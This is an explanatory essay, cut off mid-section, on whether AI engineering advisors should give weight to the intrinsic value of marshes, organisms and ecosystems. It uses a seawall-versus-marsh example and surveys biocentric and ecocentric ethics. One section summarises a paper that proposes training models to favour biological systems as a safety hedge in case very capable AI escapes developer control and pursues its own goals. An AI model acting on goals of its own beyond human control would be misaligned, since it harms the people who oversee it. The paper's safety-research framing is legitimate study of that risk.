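# Should AI advisors give weight to the intrinsic value of living systems in engineering choices?

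## What the question asks

Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and answer in ordinary prose. Engineers, planners and local officials now ask them to compare ways of solving technical problems. Some options rely on living things, such as reed beds that clean sewage or trees that hold a slope in place, while others rely on steel, concrete or software. An advisor will normally compare them on cost, safety and performance. The question is whether it should also give an option some credit for sparing or making room for organisms, species or ecosystems, on the ground that these have value in themselves, beyond their usefulness to people.

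Environmental philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether nature has intrinsic value. Whether an AI advisor should act on the answer is a newer question that needs its own arguments. Even if a marsh has intrinsic value, it might not be a language model's place to decide how much that value counts.

### A town, a wall and a marsh

Suppose that every few winters a storm pushes the sea over the old earth bank protecting a low-lying coastal town, and the council can afford one lasting remedy. It could build a concrete seawall along the shore, or it could restore a salt marsh by opening gaps in the bank. The tide would then return to the low fields behind the bank, and salt-tolerant plants would spread over the mud and slow the waves before they reached the houses. In time, the marsh would hold cordgrass, worms, crabs, young fish and wading birds. The wall would cover a strip of mudflat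 where birds feed now. The council's engineer describes both schemes to an AI advisor and asks which one the town should build.

To answer, the advisor has to predict how well each scheme will hold back a bad storm, how long it will last and what it will cost to maintain. It also has to report how each would affect living systems, here the mudflat, the fields and whatever would grow in the new marsh. To recommend one of the two, it has to weigh those effects against cost and safety.

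A simple way of scoring options shows where the weighing comes in:

$$\text{score of an option} = \sum_i p_i \times s_i \times w_i$$

The sum runs over all the effects of the option. For each effect, *p* is its probability, *s* is its size (positive for a gain, negative for a loss), and *w* is its value weight, or how much that kind of effect counts. Predicting supplies *p* and *s* for floods and budgets, reporting supplies them for plants and animals, and weighing supplies *w*. Not everyone accepts that a town should choose by adding things up, since a sum lets enough money outweigh any loss. But the formula separates two mistakes that are easy to confuse. If the advisor overstates the marsh's chance of surviving a great storm because its training biased it toward marshes, that is an error about *p*, and engineers can find it by checking the record of real marshes. Setting *w* at zero for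 the birds may also be a mistake, but storm records can't show whether it is.

The dispute is about *w*, the weight the advisor gives to the intrinsic value of a living system. People with very different views of nature can agree that the advisor should predict accurately and report fully. Someone who thinks that only humans matter still wants to know that a wall will bury a mudflat, because a fishing crew may depend on the mudflat or a law may protect it. People disagree about how much the mudflat should count once the advisor has accounted for the crew and the law.

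An accurate report of what is good or bad for living things also doesn't settle how much weight to give it. In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, O'Neill (1992) describes a gardener who knows that mild winters help greenfly to flourish and that detergent sprays kill them. These facts about what is good and bad for greenfly don't depend on her wishes, and she can still spray them without contradicting herself. O'Neill adds that one can know what is good for the AIDS virus, or for a dictatorship, and think it a duty to prevent it. So an advisor can be right that the wall would be bad for the worms in the mudflat, but this doesn't tell the town what to do unless someone gives a reason why the good of worms should count.

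### Use, existence and intrinsic value

Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else. The marsh has it as a flood defence and as a nursery for fish that people later catch. IPBES (2022), the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, found that economic and political decisions have mostly given priority to nature's market-based instrumental values. Research also favours instrumental values, though less heavily. According to Scimex's *Failure to value nature properly has led to the global biodiversity crisis*, a summary of the same assessment, 74% of the valuation studies reviewed dealt with instrumental values, 20% with intrinsic values, and 6% with relational values, which lie in people's relationships with nature. An advisor that copied common practice would therefore count mainly what the marsh does for people.

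Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its use to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking repeatedly why something is good. Helping someone in need is good because it meets the need, and meeting the need is good perhaps because it brings pleasure. At some point the answers reach something that is simply good. That thing has intrinsic value, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from it. We can ask the same questions about the town's choice. The wall is good because it keeps the water out, and that is good because people can then live safely in their homes, where most of us would stop. It is less clear where to stop with the marsh. It may be good in itself, or good only because of what it does for people (or perhaps for birds, which can suffer).

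Economists use a third term, existence value, which sounds similar to intrinsic value but is different. It is what people would pay for a thing to exist even if they never use it. *Estimating nonuse values using conjoint analysis*, which draws on two surveys about national parks in Maine, notes that many citizens benefit from the parks' existence even though they may never plan to visit. Since this benefit isn't sold, economists have to ask people about it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) list "stated preference" methods, surveys in which people choose between hypothetical options or name a price, as the usual way to estimate the non-use value of species and ecosystems.

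Existence value measures how much people would pay to keep something. If the town's main employer closes and the residents, now poorer, say they would pay half as much as before to keep the wading birds, the birds' existence value halves. Hardly anyone who believes the birds matter for their own sake would conclude that they now matter half as much. An advisor that includes existence value in its comparison accounts for how much the residents care about the birds, which is worth doing, but it gives the birds no weight of their own.

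### Three claims under one name

Even among philosophers "intrinsic value" covers several claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others. O'Neill separates three.

The basic claim, which an environmental ethic needs, is that a thing has value as an end and not just as a means. One of O'Neill's examples is a person who hopes that rain forests will still exist after humans have died out. This person cannot want the forests for any use, because nobody will be left to use them.

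A narrower claim, which O'Neill takes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that a thing has its value solely because of its non-relational properties, roughly those it would keep if nothing else existed. This differs from valuing a thing for its own sake, which people can do partly because of how it relates to other things. Suppose people prize a plant in the marsh for its own sake partly because it grows on only two other shores. If botanists then found it on every coast in the world, it would lose some of that value, though the plant itself had not changed.

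The third claim, about the source of value, is that a thing is valuable whether or not anyone values it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the example of penicillin, though to make a slightly different point. Penicillin had value for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do, but its value was that of a medicine, a means to health. Value that is independent of our opinions may therefore be purely instrumental. Conversely, the person who hopes there will be rain forests after humanity may value them for their own sake while believing that all value comes from human attitudes, including her own attitude toward a world without people.

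Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) had already separated the first two claims. She distinguished ends from means, and separately distinguished things that have value in themselves from things that get it from another source. Her well-known example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people may treasure for its own sake although it would mean little in a life without cooking. Green's *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness* (1996) applied the same distinctions to environmental philosophy, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) further supported the view that some things are valuable as ends, but not solely because of their internal properties. Langton also found a gap in Korsgaard's scheme. A man who cherishes his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage values it neither as a tool nor purely for itself. Some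 residents may feel the same way about the marsh if their grandparents once lived off it.

These distinctions matter for an AI advisor because two quick arguments for dismissing the question depend on confusing them. The first is that rarity has no place in an ethic that gives nature intrinsic value, because intrinsic value cannot depend on relations and rarity is a relation. O'Neill replies that the premises use "intrinsic value" in different senses. The second, probably more tempting to engineers, is that nature could have intrinsic value only if some values existed independently of anyone's attitudes, and that since none do, the marsh has no intrinsic value. This confuses the source of value with its object. Even if all value comes from people, people can value the marsh itself. Nor is belief in objective values enough to give the marsh intrinsic value, since W. D. Ross held that belief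 but thought that only states of conscious beings had value in themselves. A developer can therefore decide how an advisor should treat the marsh without first settling what values ultimately are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends keeping the traditional term "intrinsic value" for the value a thing has for its own sake, and leaving open whether that value depends only on the thing's non-relational properties. On that usage, a marsh can have intrinsic value partly because few like it remain.

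### Four ways to build with life

The word "biological" needs the same care. An engineer can draw on living things in at least four ways, and the town could try any of them:

- It can use organisms that stay alive and do the work, as the restored marsh would.
- It can harvest them, for instance by cutting timber for a row of breakwater posts.
- It can engineer them, perhaps by planting a strain of cordgrass that a laboratory has altered to grow faster in salt water.
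- It can copy them, by casting concrete blocks with the ridged surface of an oyster reef.

The first three are biological solutions because they use living things. The copied reef is only bio-inspired. It doesn't need to contain anything alive, and a contractor could lay it on top of a real oyster bed. A plain concrete wall is a synthetic solution because it neither uses living things nor copies them.

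Grouping the first four options together, apart from the plain wall, hides nearly everything that matters for the question of intrinsic value, though it may be reasonable for comparing performance. The marsh adds living systems to the shore, making the timber posts killed some trees, and the ridged blocks may do good or harm depending on where they go. The same problem arises away from the coast. A routing program modelled on the way ants find food may be excellent software, but it does not benefit any ants. Someone who gives weight to living systems can't rely on the label "biological" and has to ask what each option does to them.

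### How the question reached AI research

The label is prominent in *Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, March 2026), the work that brought the subject to AI research. The paper proposed measuring language models' disposition toward biological systems and changing it through further training. Bioaligned Labs, a non-profit that Northen founded, funded the work. The benchmark asks models how likely various technical approaches are to succeed, and compares "biological/biomimetic" sources of ideas with "synthetic/computational" ones. One prompt about lightweight materials counts the club of the mantis shrimp, the silk of the bagworm and the skeleton of a deep-sea sponge as biological sources. An engineer could copy all three structures without keeping any of the animals alive. The research papers they collected for training are similarly mixed, covering biomimetic materials, bio-inspired algorithms,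 cooperation among microbes, and synthetic biology (the redesign of organisms).

Northen and Wang want models to favour biology for safety reasons. Developers may fail to keep control of very capable AI systems. If that happens, what a system does to the living world will depend partly on how useful it judges the living world to be. They want models to learn that biological systems are "poorly understood and irreplaceable sources of value" for a wide range of objectives. They hope this would give a model a reason to preserve such systems whatever its own goals turned out to be. They present this as speculation and call the result a "soft constraint", a weak addition to other safety methods.

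This argument is purely instrumental, which makes it attractive because it does not require a machine to share anyone's ethics. But it supports protecting the town's marsh only while the marsh is useful. If researchers had already learned all that they could use from it, or could keep the interesting microbes in a freezer, the argument would give little reason not to pave over the rest. The argument also concerns usefulness to an AI system with its own goals, whereas the town's advisor is supposed to work for the town. Northen and Wang's reasoning does not support the claim that an advisor should give living systems weight because of their intrinsic value, so that claim needs a separate defence.

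### The main answers

Biocentrists hold that every living organism has moral standing, meaning that its good must count for its own sake. Ecocentrists extend such standing or intrinsic value to wholes such as species and ecosystems. On either view, the advisor should give the marsh some weight beyond its uses. Others argue that no substitute could make up for losing some living systems, so an advisor should be slower to recommend destroying them than their price would suggest. People who tie moral standing to humanity, or to sentience (the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad), disagree with both groups. They say that the birds may count, but that the cordgrass and the marsh matter only for the sake of the people and animals that depend on them. Some who accept that nature has intrinsic value still want the advisor to report the effects and let the council decide how much weight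 to give them, because it is the council's town. Others would let the advisor weigh living systems but deny that this favours the biological option, because such options can also kill or displace living things. The problem may instead be that models' predictions of how well biological options work are wrong, in which case the models need better predictions rather than an added weight.

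## The case that living things and ecosystems have value of their own

Biocentrists and ecocentrists believe that destroying living things can be wrong even when no person is worse off. The town's choice is a poor test of this belief because people nearly always lose something, if only a view, when a mudflat or marsh disappears. A cleaner test requires imagining a world with no people left.

### The last man

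In *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, Routley (1973) imagined the last survivor of a worldwide catastrophe. Before he dies, the man kills every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly where that matters. No one will be left to miss or need them. Routley thought most of us would judge that the man does wrong. He also thought the main Western ethical traditions could not explain why, because, as he summarized them, they let people do as they please as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves.

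In *The Ethics of the Environment*, an anthology that reprints the paper, Attfield (2008) retells the case with a man who chops down a tree for no good reason. This version is a better test of whether living things have value of their own. Someone who thinks that only sentient creatures count can still condemn the original massacre, because even a painless death deprives an animal of whatever it would have enjoyed. That objection doesn't apply to the tree, which, as far as anyone knows, enjoys nothing.

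If it is wrong for the last man to fell the tree, then loss to people or animals can't be the whole explanation. In the scoring formula, the case is evidence that *w* is not zero for a tree. It tells us much less about how large *w* is, because the last man gains nothing by felling the tree, so any weight above zero is enough to make felling it wrong. The town has homes to protect, and the example doesn't help it decide whether a strip of mudflat matters as much as a garden shed or a whole street.

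Some critics accept that the man does wrong but deny that the tree's value is the reason. Attfield reports that John Passmore (1974) and Thomas Hill (1983) thought he falls short of a human ideal. Hill's own example was a rich eccentric who bought a house, cut down its old avocado tree and covered the garden with asphalt. Hill asked what sort of person would do such a thing, instead of looking for a right that the eccentric had violated. He suggested that someone so indifferent to living things probably lacks humility about his own place in the world.

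Attfield records the obvious reply that there must be some reason why felling the tree is reckless or destructive. We don't call a man a vandal for kicking a pebble along an empty beach. Hill's side can answer that a bad trait can show itself where it does no damage. A man who enjoys stabbing lifelike dummies may be cruel even though dummies have no value of their own. But we find this disturbing because the dummies resemble people, who do matter. Hill's side needs a similar explanation for trees, which is harder to find.

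In a thought experiment, Donald Scherer (1982) compared imaginary planets, including Lifeless, which has no organisms, and Flora, which has organisms that photosynthesise, repair themselves and reproduce, but no animals. According to Attfield, most people see something intrinsically wrong with destroying Flora but not with destroying Lifeless, though he concedes that not everyone shares these judgements. Recklessness alone doesn't explain the difference, because blowing up either planet for no reason seems equally reckless. People may also be picturing Flora as beautiful, or as a place where animals might one day evolve. Still, the comparison makes it more likely that many people value plant life as an end, and aren't only judging whoever destroys it.

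### Interests without feeling

Because a widely shared intuition can be mistaken, biocentrists have looked for an argument to support this one. In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), Kenneth Goodpaster asked which things moral agents must consider for their own sake. The usual answer was things that can feel. Goodpaster thought the ability to feel was a common sign of having interests, not a requirement for having them.

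Goodpaster started from the idea that we can owe consideration to anything we can help or harm. A tree qualifies because it needs light and water, and someone could sensibly defend those needs if a developer proposed to pave the ground around it. Feeling appears to have evolved in certain organisms because it helped them stay alive. Pain warns an animal of damage, and pleasure draws it toward food or a mate. Goodpaster found it arbitrary to give moral importance to feeling but none to the life it protects, and he concluded that being alive was the only criterion that wasn't arbitrary.

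*'Back Together Again' Again* (Callicott, 1998) shows how the same conclusion can follow from ordinary moral reasoning. If I insist that others treat me as an end and they ask why, I point to some capacity of mine, and consistency then obliges me to respect everyone else who has it. If I chose rationality, infants and people with severe dementia would have no claim on anyone, so I have to choose something less demanding, such as the capacity to suffer, which many animals share. Some philosophers drop the requirement of consciousness altogether. Callicott calls them "conativists" because they hold that every organism strives toward an end, even if unconsciously. On their view, a tree has interests even though it isn't aware of them.

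That last step is weaker than the others. We give up rationality as the criterion because it excludes infants, and we were already sure that infants count. We aren't similarly sure that plants count, so we don't have the same reason to give up sentience. The conclusion therefore depends on Goodpaster's claim that feeling matters only as a means to staying alive, and an opponent can reply that pain is bad because of how it feels, whatever it evolved to do. Similarly, parental love may have evolved because it helped parents spread their genes, but hardly anyone concludes that love matters only as a means to spreading genes.

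Goodpaster also separated whether a thing counts from how much it counts. Someone could accept his whole argument and still give a blade of cordgrass almost no weight compared with a child, or even a crab.

### Taylor's argument from a good of one's own

Paul Taylor developed biocentrism more fully than anyone before him. *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (Taylor, 1981) connects an attitude toward nature with the beliefs that support it and the rules that follow from it. He expanded the theory into a 1986 book, *Respect for Nature*.

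Taylor (2005), in *La ética del respeto a la naturaleza*, the Spanish edition of his 1981 essay, begins with the claim that every organism has a good of its own. We can benefit or harm the organism itself, regardless of the effect on anything else. An organism does well when it is healthy and can cope with its surroundings through each stage of its species' normal life. It need not be aware of this. Taylor assumes that trees have no knowledge, desires or feelings, but argues that crushing a tree's roots with a bulldozer still harms the tree and watering it does it good.

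A guided missile also pursues a goal, so critics ask whether it too has a good of its own. Taylor leaves that question open for self-regulating machines because he is writing about wild organisms in natural ecosystems. He also sets aside organisms that people have bred and managed for human purposes. He doesn't deny that they have a good, but his theory covers them only when producing or using them affects wild things. It would cover the crabs living among the town's laboratory-altered cordgrass, but not the cordgrass itself.

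The next part of the theory is what Taylor calls the biocentric outlook, which consists of four beliefs. As Abplanalp sets them out, they are:

- Humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other living things.
- All species form a system in which each organism's survival and chances of doing well depend on its relations to others as well as on its physical surroundings.
- Each organism is a "teleological center of life", a unique individual pursuing its own good in its own way.
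- Humans are not inherently superior to other living things.

Taylor argued for the last belief by questioning the standards people use to claim superiority over other species. People point to reason and moral judgement, but cheetahs run faster than we do and eagles see further. When we treat reasoning as the deciding ability, we judge other species by what is useful in a human life.

Taylor thought that anyone who accepts this outlook will find it fitting to regard every wild organism as having inherent worth. He means that all moral agents must give the organism's good some weight when their actions affect it, and must treat its flourishing as worth promoting for its own sake. If no species is superior, all organisms have this worth equally. Taylor calls the attitude of seeing them this way respect for nature, and he models it on respect for persons. It doesn't require fondness, so someone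 who finds lugworms disgusting can still respect them, just as we can respect the rights of people we dislike.

Showing that a living thing has inherent worth is harder than showing that it has a good of its own. Biologists can establish that salt water is good for cordgrass and bad for clover, but knowing what is good for an organism doesn't by itself give us a reason to promote it. O'Neill gives the example of a gardener who knows what is good for greenfly and still sprays them. Taylor acknowledges, when he defines inherent worth, that he isn't yet arguing that anything has it, so he needs the biocentric outlook to supply the reason. Most biologists could accept the first three beliefs in that outlook, with some quarrels over the word "pursuing", and still think that plants don't matter morally. His case therefore depends mainly on the fourth belief, that humans are not superior, and his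 argument for it is incomplete. Even if he is right that our usual reasons for ranking humans first are biased, it doesn't follow that a lugworm and a person have equal worth, or that the lugworm has any.

Taylor argued, without claiming to have a proof, that an informed and rational person would find the biocentric outlook reasonable and, having accepted it, would see respect for living things as the appropriate attitude. *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983) responds to Gene Spitler's objections that nobody could actually adopt the outlook and that it made killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing humans. Taylor maintained that adopting it was both possible and reasonable. A developer who found the outlook reasonable would have grounds for giving organisms some weight, but would need more than Taylor provides to justify giving them equal weight.

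### Taylor's rules for conflicts

People can't eat, build or travel without harming other organisms, so a theory of equal worth needs rules for such conflicts. Taylor proposed five in his book. *Human-Centered or Ecocentric Environmental Ethics?* (1995) names all of them except the principle of distributive justice as a way to settle clashes between human and environmental ethics. By "basic" interests, Taylor means roughly what an organism needs to live and stay healthy.

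| Principle | What it allows or requires | On the town's shore |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | People may protect themselves against organisms that threaten their life or basic health. | It gives no licence to bury the mudflat, because the danger comes from the sea and not from the worms. |
| Proportionality | A non-basic human interest that is at odds with respect for nature must give way to the basic interests of wild organisms. | The town may not clear the mudflat to make shooting birds for sport easier. |
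| Minimum wrong | A non-basic interest that is compatible with respect for nature may prevail, if people pursue it in the way that does least harm. | The town may build a coast road if no other route would harm fewer organisms. |
| Distributive justice | Where basic interests conflict and the organisms are harmless, both sides should get a fair share. | The town may protect lives, but it should look for a scheme that leaves room for the shore's wildlife. |
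| Restitutive justice | Those who cause harm under the two preceding principles owe compensation. | If the wall buries mudflat, the town should create or protect habitat elsewhere. |

The principle that applies to the flood scheme depends on what the flood threatens. If a bad storm could drown people, basic interests conflict and the question is how to share fairly. A set of course notes, *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, shows how this works with food. Taylor holds that plants and animals have equal worth, but he still recommends vegetarianism, because growing vegetables for people takes much less land than growing feed for livestock and so leaves more of the planet for other living things. By similar reasoning, the town should prefer a defence that keeps people safe on less of the shore. One of Taylor's methods for sharing fairly is to fit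 what people build into its surroundings so that wild communities can survive there.

Opening the bank for the marsh would let salt water into the fields and kill the wild plants, earthworms and beetles living there, and Taylor's rules require the town to consider those deaths as well. If the fields are large and the strip under the wall is narrow, the wall might kill fewer organisms, and the rules could then favour a wall with compensation elsewhere. To apply the rules, an advisor would need to survey both sites, including the fields, even though nobody thinks of them as a nature reserve.

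If the flood threatens only parked cars and a golf course, the principle of minimum wrong applies, and this part of Taylor's theory is harder to defend. Another set of course notes, *Priority Principles (and Duties)*, observes that Taylor would let people destroy habitat to build a library, and asks whether this is compatible with equal worth. Nobody thinks a town may kill residents to build a library, even if it kills as few as possible. Taylor can reply that libraries are central to the kind of lives people have reason to want. But then he is letting something important to humans outweigh other organisms' lives, which looks much like giving humans more weight.

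Callicott finds the same difficulty in Taylor's treatment of parasites. If a person and the worms in her stomach have equal worth, Taylor can't justify killing the worms by saying that she matters more, so he has to call it self-defence. Most people who want an advisor to give weight to living things would probably find it easier to drop the claim of equal worth than to defend it here.

### Value in the whole

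Taylor admits that a population or biological community can do well or badly, but he thinks its good is only how well its members do, on average, from one generation to the next. *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, another set of notes on his book, explains that he concentrates on individuals because only individuals are alive. This focus leaves out much of what conservationists want to protect. They worry far more about the last population of a rare orchid than about an equal number of dandelions.

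In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the American forester and hunter Aldo Leopold urged people to think of themselves as members of a community that also includes soils, waters, plants and animals. He wrote that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic ...", and wrong when it tends otherwise.

Callicott (1980), in *Animal Liberation*, turned this "land ethic" into a theory with some startling consequences. If the good of the community is the ultimate measure of right and wrong, killing deer may be a duty where their numbers are ruining a forest. It may also be right to remove beavers, intelligent and sensitive as they appear to be, if their dams are silting up a clear stream on which fish, insects and ospreys depend. Certain bacteria might deserve more respect than dogs because they contribute more to the health of the whole. Callicott judged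 the relative value of plants, animals, soils and waters by the good of the community they form, which he didn't treat as something over and above them.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, called the community a "fictitious body" whose interest was the sum of its members' interests. Callicott answered with Bentham's own comparison between a community and a body. Exercise is good for a person although it stresses and even kills some of her cells, so her good is not the sum of what is good for each cell. He argued that ecology lets us see a landscape as a whole in a similar way. The comparison is limited, because a person feels better after exercise but no single subject is better off when a forest thrives. Callicott admitted that the link from ecological facts to duties might be more psychological than logical. Once people see the land as a community to which they belong, their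 consciences tend to respond as they do to other communities.

It is also hard to say where one biotic community ends and another begins. Attfield notes that the criteria for the identity of ecosystems, let alone their integrity, are unclear. On the town's shore, where the boundary is drawn could decide the outcome. The fields behind the old bank are a biotic community that may have been stable for two centuries, and letting in the tide would destroy it. But if the relevant community is the whole estuary, which lost most of its marshes when people built the banks, letting in the tide repairs it. An advisor applying Leopold's principle would have to choose the scale before reaching an answer.

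Holmes Rolston, in *Environmental Ethics* (1988), tried to attribute value to both organisms and wholes such as ecosystems. As Callicott explains the theory, every organism has a base level of intrinsic value, animals have more because they can feel, and humans have still more because they are self-aware and can act morally. Rolston could therefore rank a person above a stomach worm without appealing to self-defence. To protect ecosystems, he added "systemic value", which belongs to the natural processes that produce and sustain organisms. Callicott objects that this has less support than the rest of the theory. Rolston defends an organism's value by pointing to the good it pursues, and an ecosystem doesn't pursue anything in that sense.

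In a later essay, *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*, Rolston attacks the habit of describing everything worth conserving as a service to people. He accepts erosion control and a sense of place as reasons for conservation, but objects when such benefits become the only reasons, so that justice, as he puts it, is for "just us". Many people share this reaction. A report that lists the marsh as flood protection, a fish nursery and recreation seems to leave something out. But the reaction doesn't show whether the report omits the value of the marsh as a system or the combined value of the creatures in it.

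### Individuals against wholes

It matters which of the two is missing, because a weight on organisms and a weight on ecosystems can lead to opposite advice. Suppose the town restores its marsh and rare terns begin to nest there. Then rats arrive from a cargo ship and eat the eggs. Wardens propose to poison 200 rats, which they expect would save 50 chicks this year and keep the colony from dying out. If we give each animal a weight of 1 and let *E* stand for any additional value in keeping the colony as part of the marsh, the score for the cull is

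$$50 - 200 + E$$

When *E* is zero, the cull's total is −150, so an advisor that counts only individuals will recommend against it. The recommendation changes once *E* exceeds 150. These figures are all invented, and Taylor judged by duties rather than by adding up organisms. But he too would be reluctant to approve the cull, because he held that we have a duty not to kill wild organisms that do us no harm and a duty not to take sides between them. An ecocentrist would probably approve it at once. In a real case of this kind, Rolston defended shooting feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save endangered plants.

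The two views sometimes agree. Over twenty years the rats might kill more chicks than the wardens would kill rats, and then even a simple count of lives could justify the cull. Callicott also mentions Gary Varner, who puts sentient animals first but accepts "therapeutic hunting" of deer that would otherwise multiply and wreck their habitat. A longer time horizon removes some conflicts, but not one like San Clemente's if saving a few plants means killing many more goats, because the goats killed would outnumber the plants saved even if every organism counted equally.

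In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan called the land ethic "environmental fascism" because it would sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. He imagined someone who must kill either a rare wildflower or a member of the plentiful human species. If the flower contributes more to the biotic community, Leopold's principle appears to favour sparing the flower. Anyone who applied the principle alone, as Callicott had seemed to in 1980, would find that conclusion hard to avoid. This is also a reason not to build an AI advisor that treats the good of ecosystems as its only standard.

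By 1998 Callicott had repudiated many of the conclusions of his earlier essay. He now argued that we belong to many communities at once, from the family to the nation to the biotic community, and that each creates duties. The land ethic adds to the duties we already have toward people. When duties conflict, he gives priority to those from older and closer communities over those from newer and more impersonal ones, but a stronger interest can reverse that order. Parents should feed their own children before other people's, but they shouldn't buy their children luxuries while the neighbours' children go hungry.

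Callicott's main example is the spotted owl, which lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest. Varner had objected that, if closer communities come first, Callicott would have to side with 10,000 loggers whose jobs depended on cutting those forests. Callicott answers that the loggers stand to lose a livelihood, for which others can compensate them, while the owl faces extinction and the forest community faces destruction. The stronger interest therefore overrides the usual priority of the closer community. He adds that the loggers' lives would come first if the choice were between killing old trees and killing loggers. This reply also answers Regan's example, since the human being belongs to a closer community and has a life at stake.

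For the town, these rules would put protection from deadly floods ahead of the mudflat. They might put the mudflat ahead of a lower maintenance bill if building the wall would destroy the whole habitat and not just a strip of it. Many people would say something similar anyway, which makes the theory more attractive than its 1980 version. But Callicott's way of comparing interests has a problem. Earlier in the same article, he says that species, biotic communities and ecosystems have no interests as such, and he uses this against philosophers who try to give them moral standing as Taylor does for organisms. He then treats the threatened destruction of a forest community as a stronger interest than the loggers' jobs. Individual owls and trees may have interests in surviving, but by his own account the community itself does not. Callicott needs another way to measure how much is at stake when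 a whole ecosystem disappears, and his two rules don't supply one.

### From intrinsic value to a weight in advice

Even if one of these theories is right and the mudflat, or at least the worms in it, has intrinsic value, an advisor should count that value only if some further claims are true.

On Attfield's definition, the intrinsic value of a creature's condition gives people a reason to protect, cherish or promote it. But these are different responses. The last man thought experiment shows at most that we have a reason not to destroy living things. That supports counting the mudflat under the wall as a loss. Counting the future marsh as a gain requires the stronger claim that we have a reason to bring more living things into existence. Taylor asks us to promote the good of organisms as well as avoid harming them, but helping existing crabs is different from making room for new ones.

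We may also have a reason to protect something without owing it a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a thing has moral standing only if someone can wrong it. Taylor thinks we can wrong a tree. Callicott, among others, thinks all value comes from valuers, and he acknowledges that he therefore has to explain why we should value old forests for their own sake and not, say, a pair of worn-out shoes. On his view, the town could have good reason to spare the mudflat even if the mudflat has no claim against the town. An advisor could then give an ecosystem weight without treating it as another party whose interests the advisor must represent.

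The reason must also be strong enough to affect real choices, and none of these philosophers gives a rate for trading one value against another. Goodpaster leaves open how much weight living things should get, and Rolston ranks kinds of beings without saying how much more one counts than the next. Taylor and Callicott give priority rules, which can settle extreme cases but leave a wide range of cases in between unsettled. A council deciding whether saving a hectare of mudflat justifies an extra million in building costs will not find the answer in their work.

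Giving weight to intrinsic value may not change what an advisor recommends. Sterba argues that the most defensible human-centred ethics and the most defensible alternative to it would lead us to accept the same principles of environmental justice. If that is right, an advisor that took full account of what people need from nature, now and in the future, might already recommend what a biocentrist would. But Sterba's claim is about general principles, and the two ethics may agree less on how to apply them to a particular site. Intrinsic value could still change the recommendation where a habitat is of little use to anyone and stands in the way of a cheaper scheme.

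Even then, the reasons apply primarily to the council. Taylor assigns his duties to rational and autonomous agents, and it is doubtful that a language model is one. An advisor with no duties toward worms can still report what the wall would do to them, just as a surveyor with no stake in a house should still tell the buyer about the cracks. To justify letting the worms' value decide the recommendation, we would also need a claim about what advisors owe the people who consult them, which theories about the value of living things don't contain.

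## The argument that living systems cannot be replaced

Many people who hesitate to call a marsh valuable in itself readily say that nothing could replace it. If they are right, an advisor should be slow to recommend destroying a marsh even when that is the cheaper option. But they could mean at least three things: that nothing else would perform the marsh's functions, that no other marsh would be the same one, or that destroying it would permanently lose knowledge and options. These claims need different evidence, and only the second has much to do with intrinsic value.

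The town's choice so far involves a mudflat, some fields and a marsh that doesn't exist yet. We need an older living system to test the claims. Suppose a few hectares of old salt marsh survive at one end of the shore, outside the earth bank, and the cheapest route for the seawall crosses them.

### When nothing else does the same work

Economists disagree about how far manufactured things can stand in for nature. Defenders of weak sustainability hold that a generation that uses up a forest does not wrong its successors if it leaves them enough machinery, buildings and knowledge to live as well. Defenders of strong sustainability reply that some parts of nature serve essential functions that nothing else can. They call these parts critical natural capital. The ozone layer is a clear example, because nobody knows how to replace it.

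Unlike the ozone layer, a few hectares of marsh can usually be replaced one function at a time. A wall can stop waves, a hatchery can raise young fish and a treatment works can clean water. Each substitute may cost more or work less well, but an ordinary comparison of options can allow for that. It is harder to find one substitute that does all these jobs and also rises as silt settles on it, as a healthy marsh does. Losing one marsh is also more likely to leave young fish short of habitat in an estuary with two marshes than in one with fifty. Whether the old marsh is irreplaceable in this sense therefore depends on which function we mean, how many other marshes are left and what engineers can currently build.

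The most obvious substitute for an old marsh is a new one. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues (2012) combined data from 621 restored or newly created wetlands around the world. Even a century after restoration, measures of the wetlands' plant and animal communities averaged 26% below those of comparable undamaged wetlands, and measures of chemical processes such as carbon storage averaged 23% below. These averages cover very different places, and some wetlands recover much faster than others. But they suggest that if a council buries the old marsh and creates an equal area of new marsh, the new one will probably perform some functions less well for longer than any current council member will live.

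Conservation planners have a more exact measure of irreplaceability, which they use to choose sites for nature reserves. Pressey, Johnson and Wilson (1994) proposed scoring a site by how often it appears among the combinations of sites that would meet a conservation target. Suppose planners can protect two of an estuary's four marshes and want the pair to contain two rare plants. Sea-heath grows only at marsh A, and a sea lavender grows at B, C and D. Three pairs of marshes meet the target, and all three include A, so A scores 1. The other marshes score one third each. If a botanist then finds sea-heath at B as well, five pairs meet the target and three of them include A, so A's score falls to 0.6.

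Marsh A itself has not changed. The score measures how much planners need a site to reach a target they have already chosen, but not whether the target is worth reaching. An advisor can still use it to replace a vague claim that a place is special with one that a botanist can check.

This argument holds even if the marsh has no intrinsic value. If nothing else does what the marsh does, losing it greatly harms the people and animals that depend on it. The size of the effect, *s*, in the scoring formula is then large, and an advisor that gave weight only to people should take the loss just as seriously.

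### Plastic trees and perfect copies

In the early 1970s, officials in Los Angeles County put plastic trees along the middle of a boulevard where there was too little soil for real ones. Martin Krieger, a planner, guessed in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973) that very little was wrong with them. He argued that people learn which landscapes to value, so planners could teach them to enjoy artificial ones. He also thought that justice sometimes required spending money on the poor instead of on preserving rare places.

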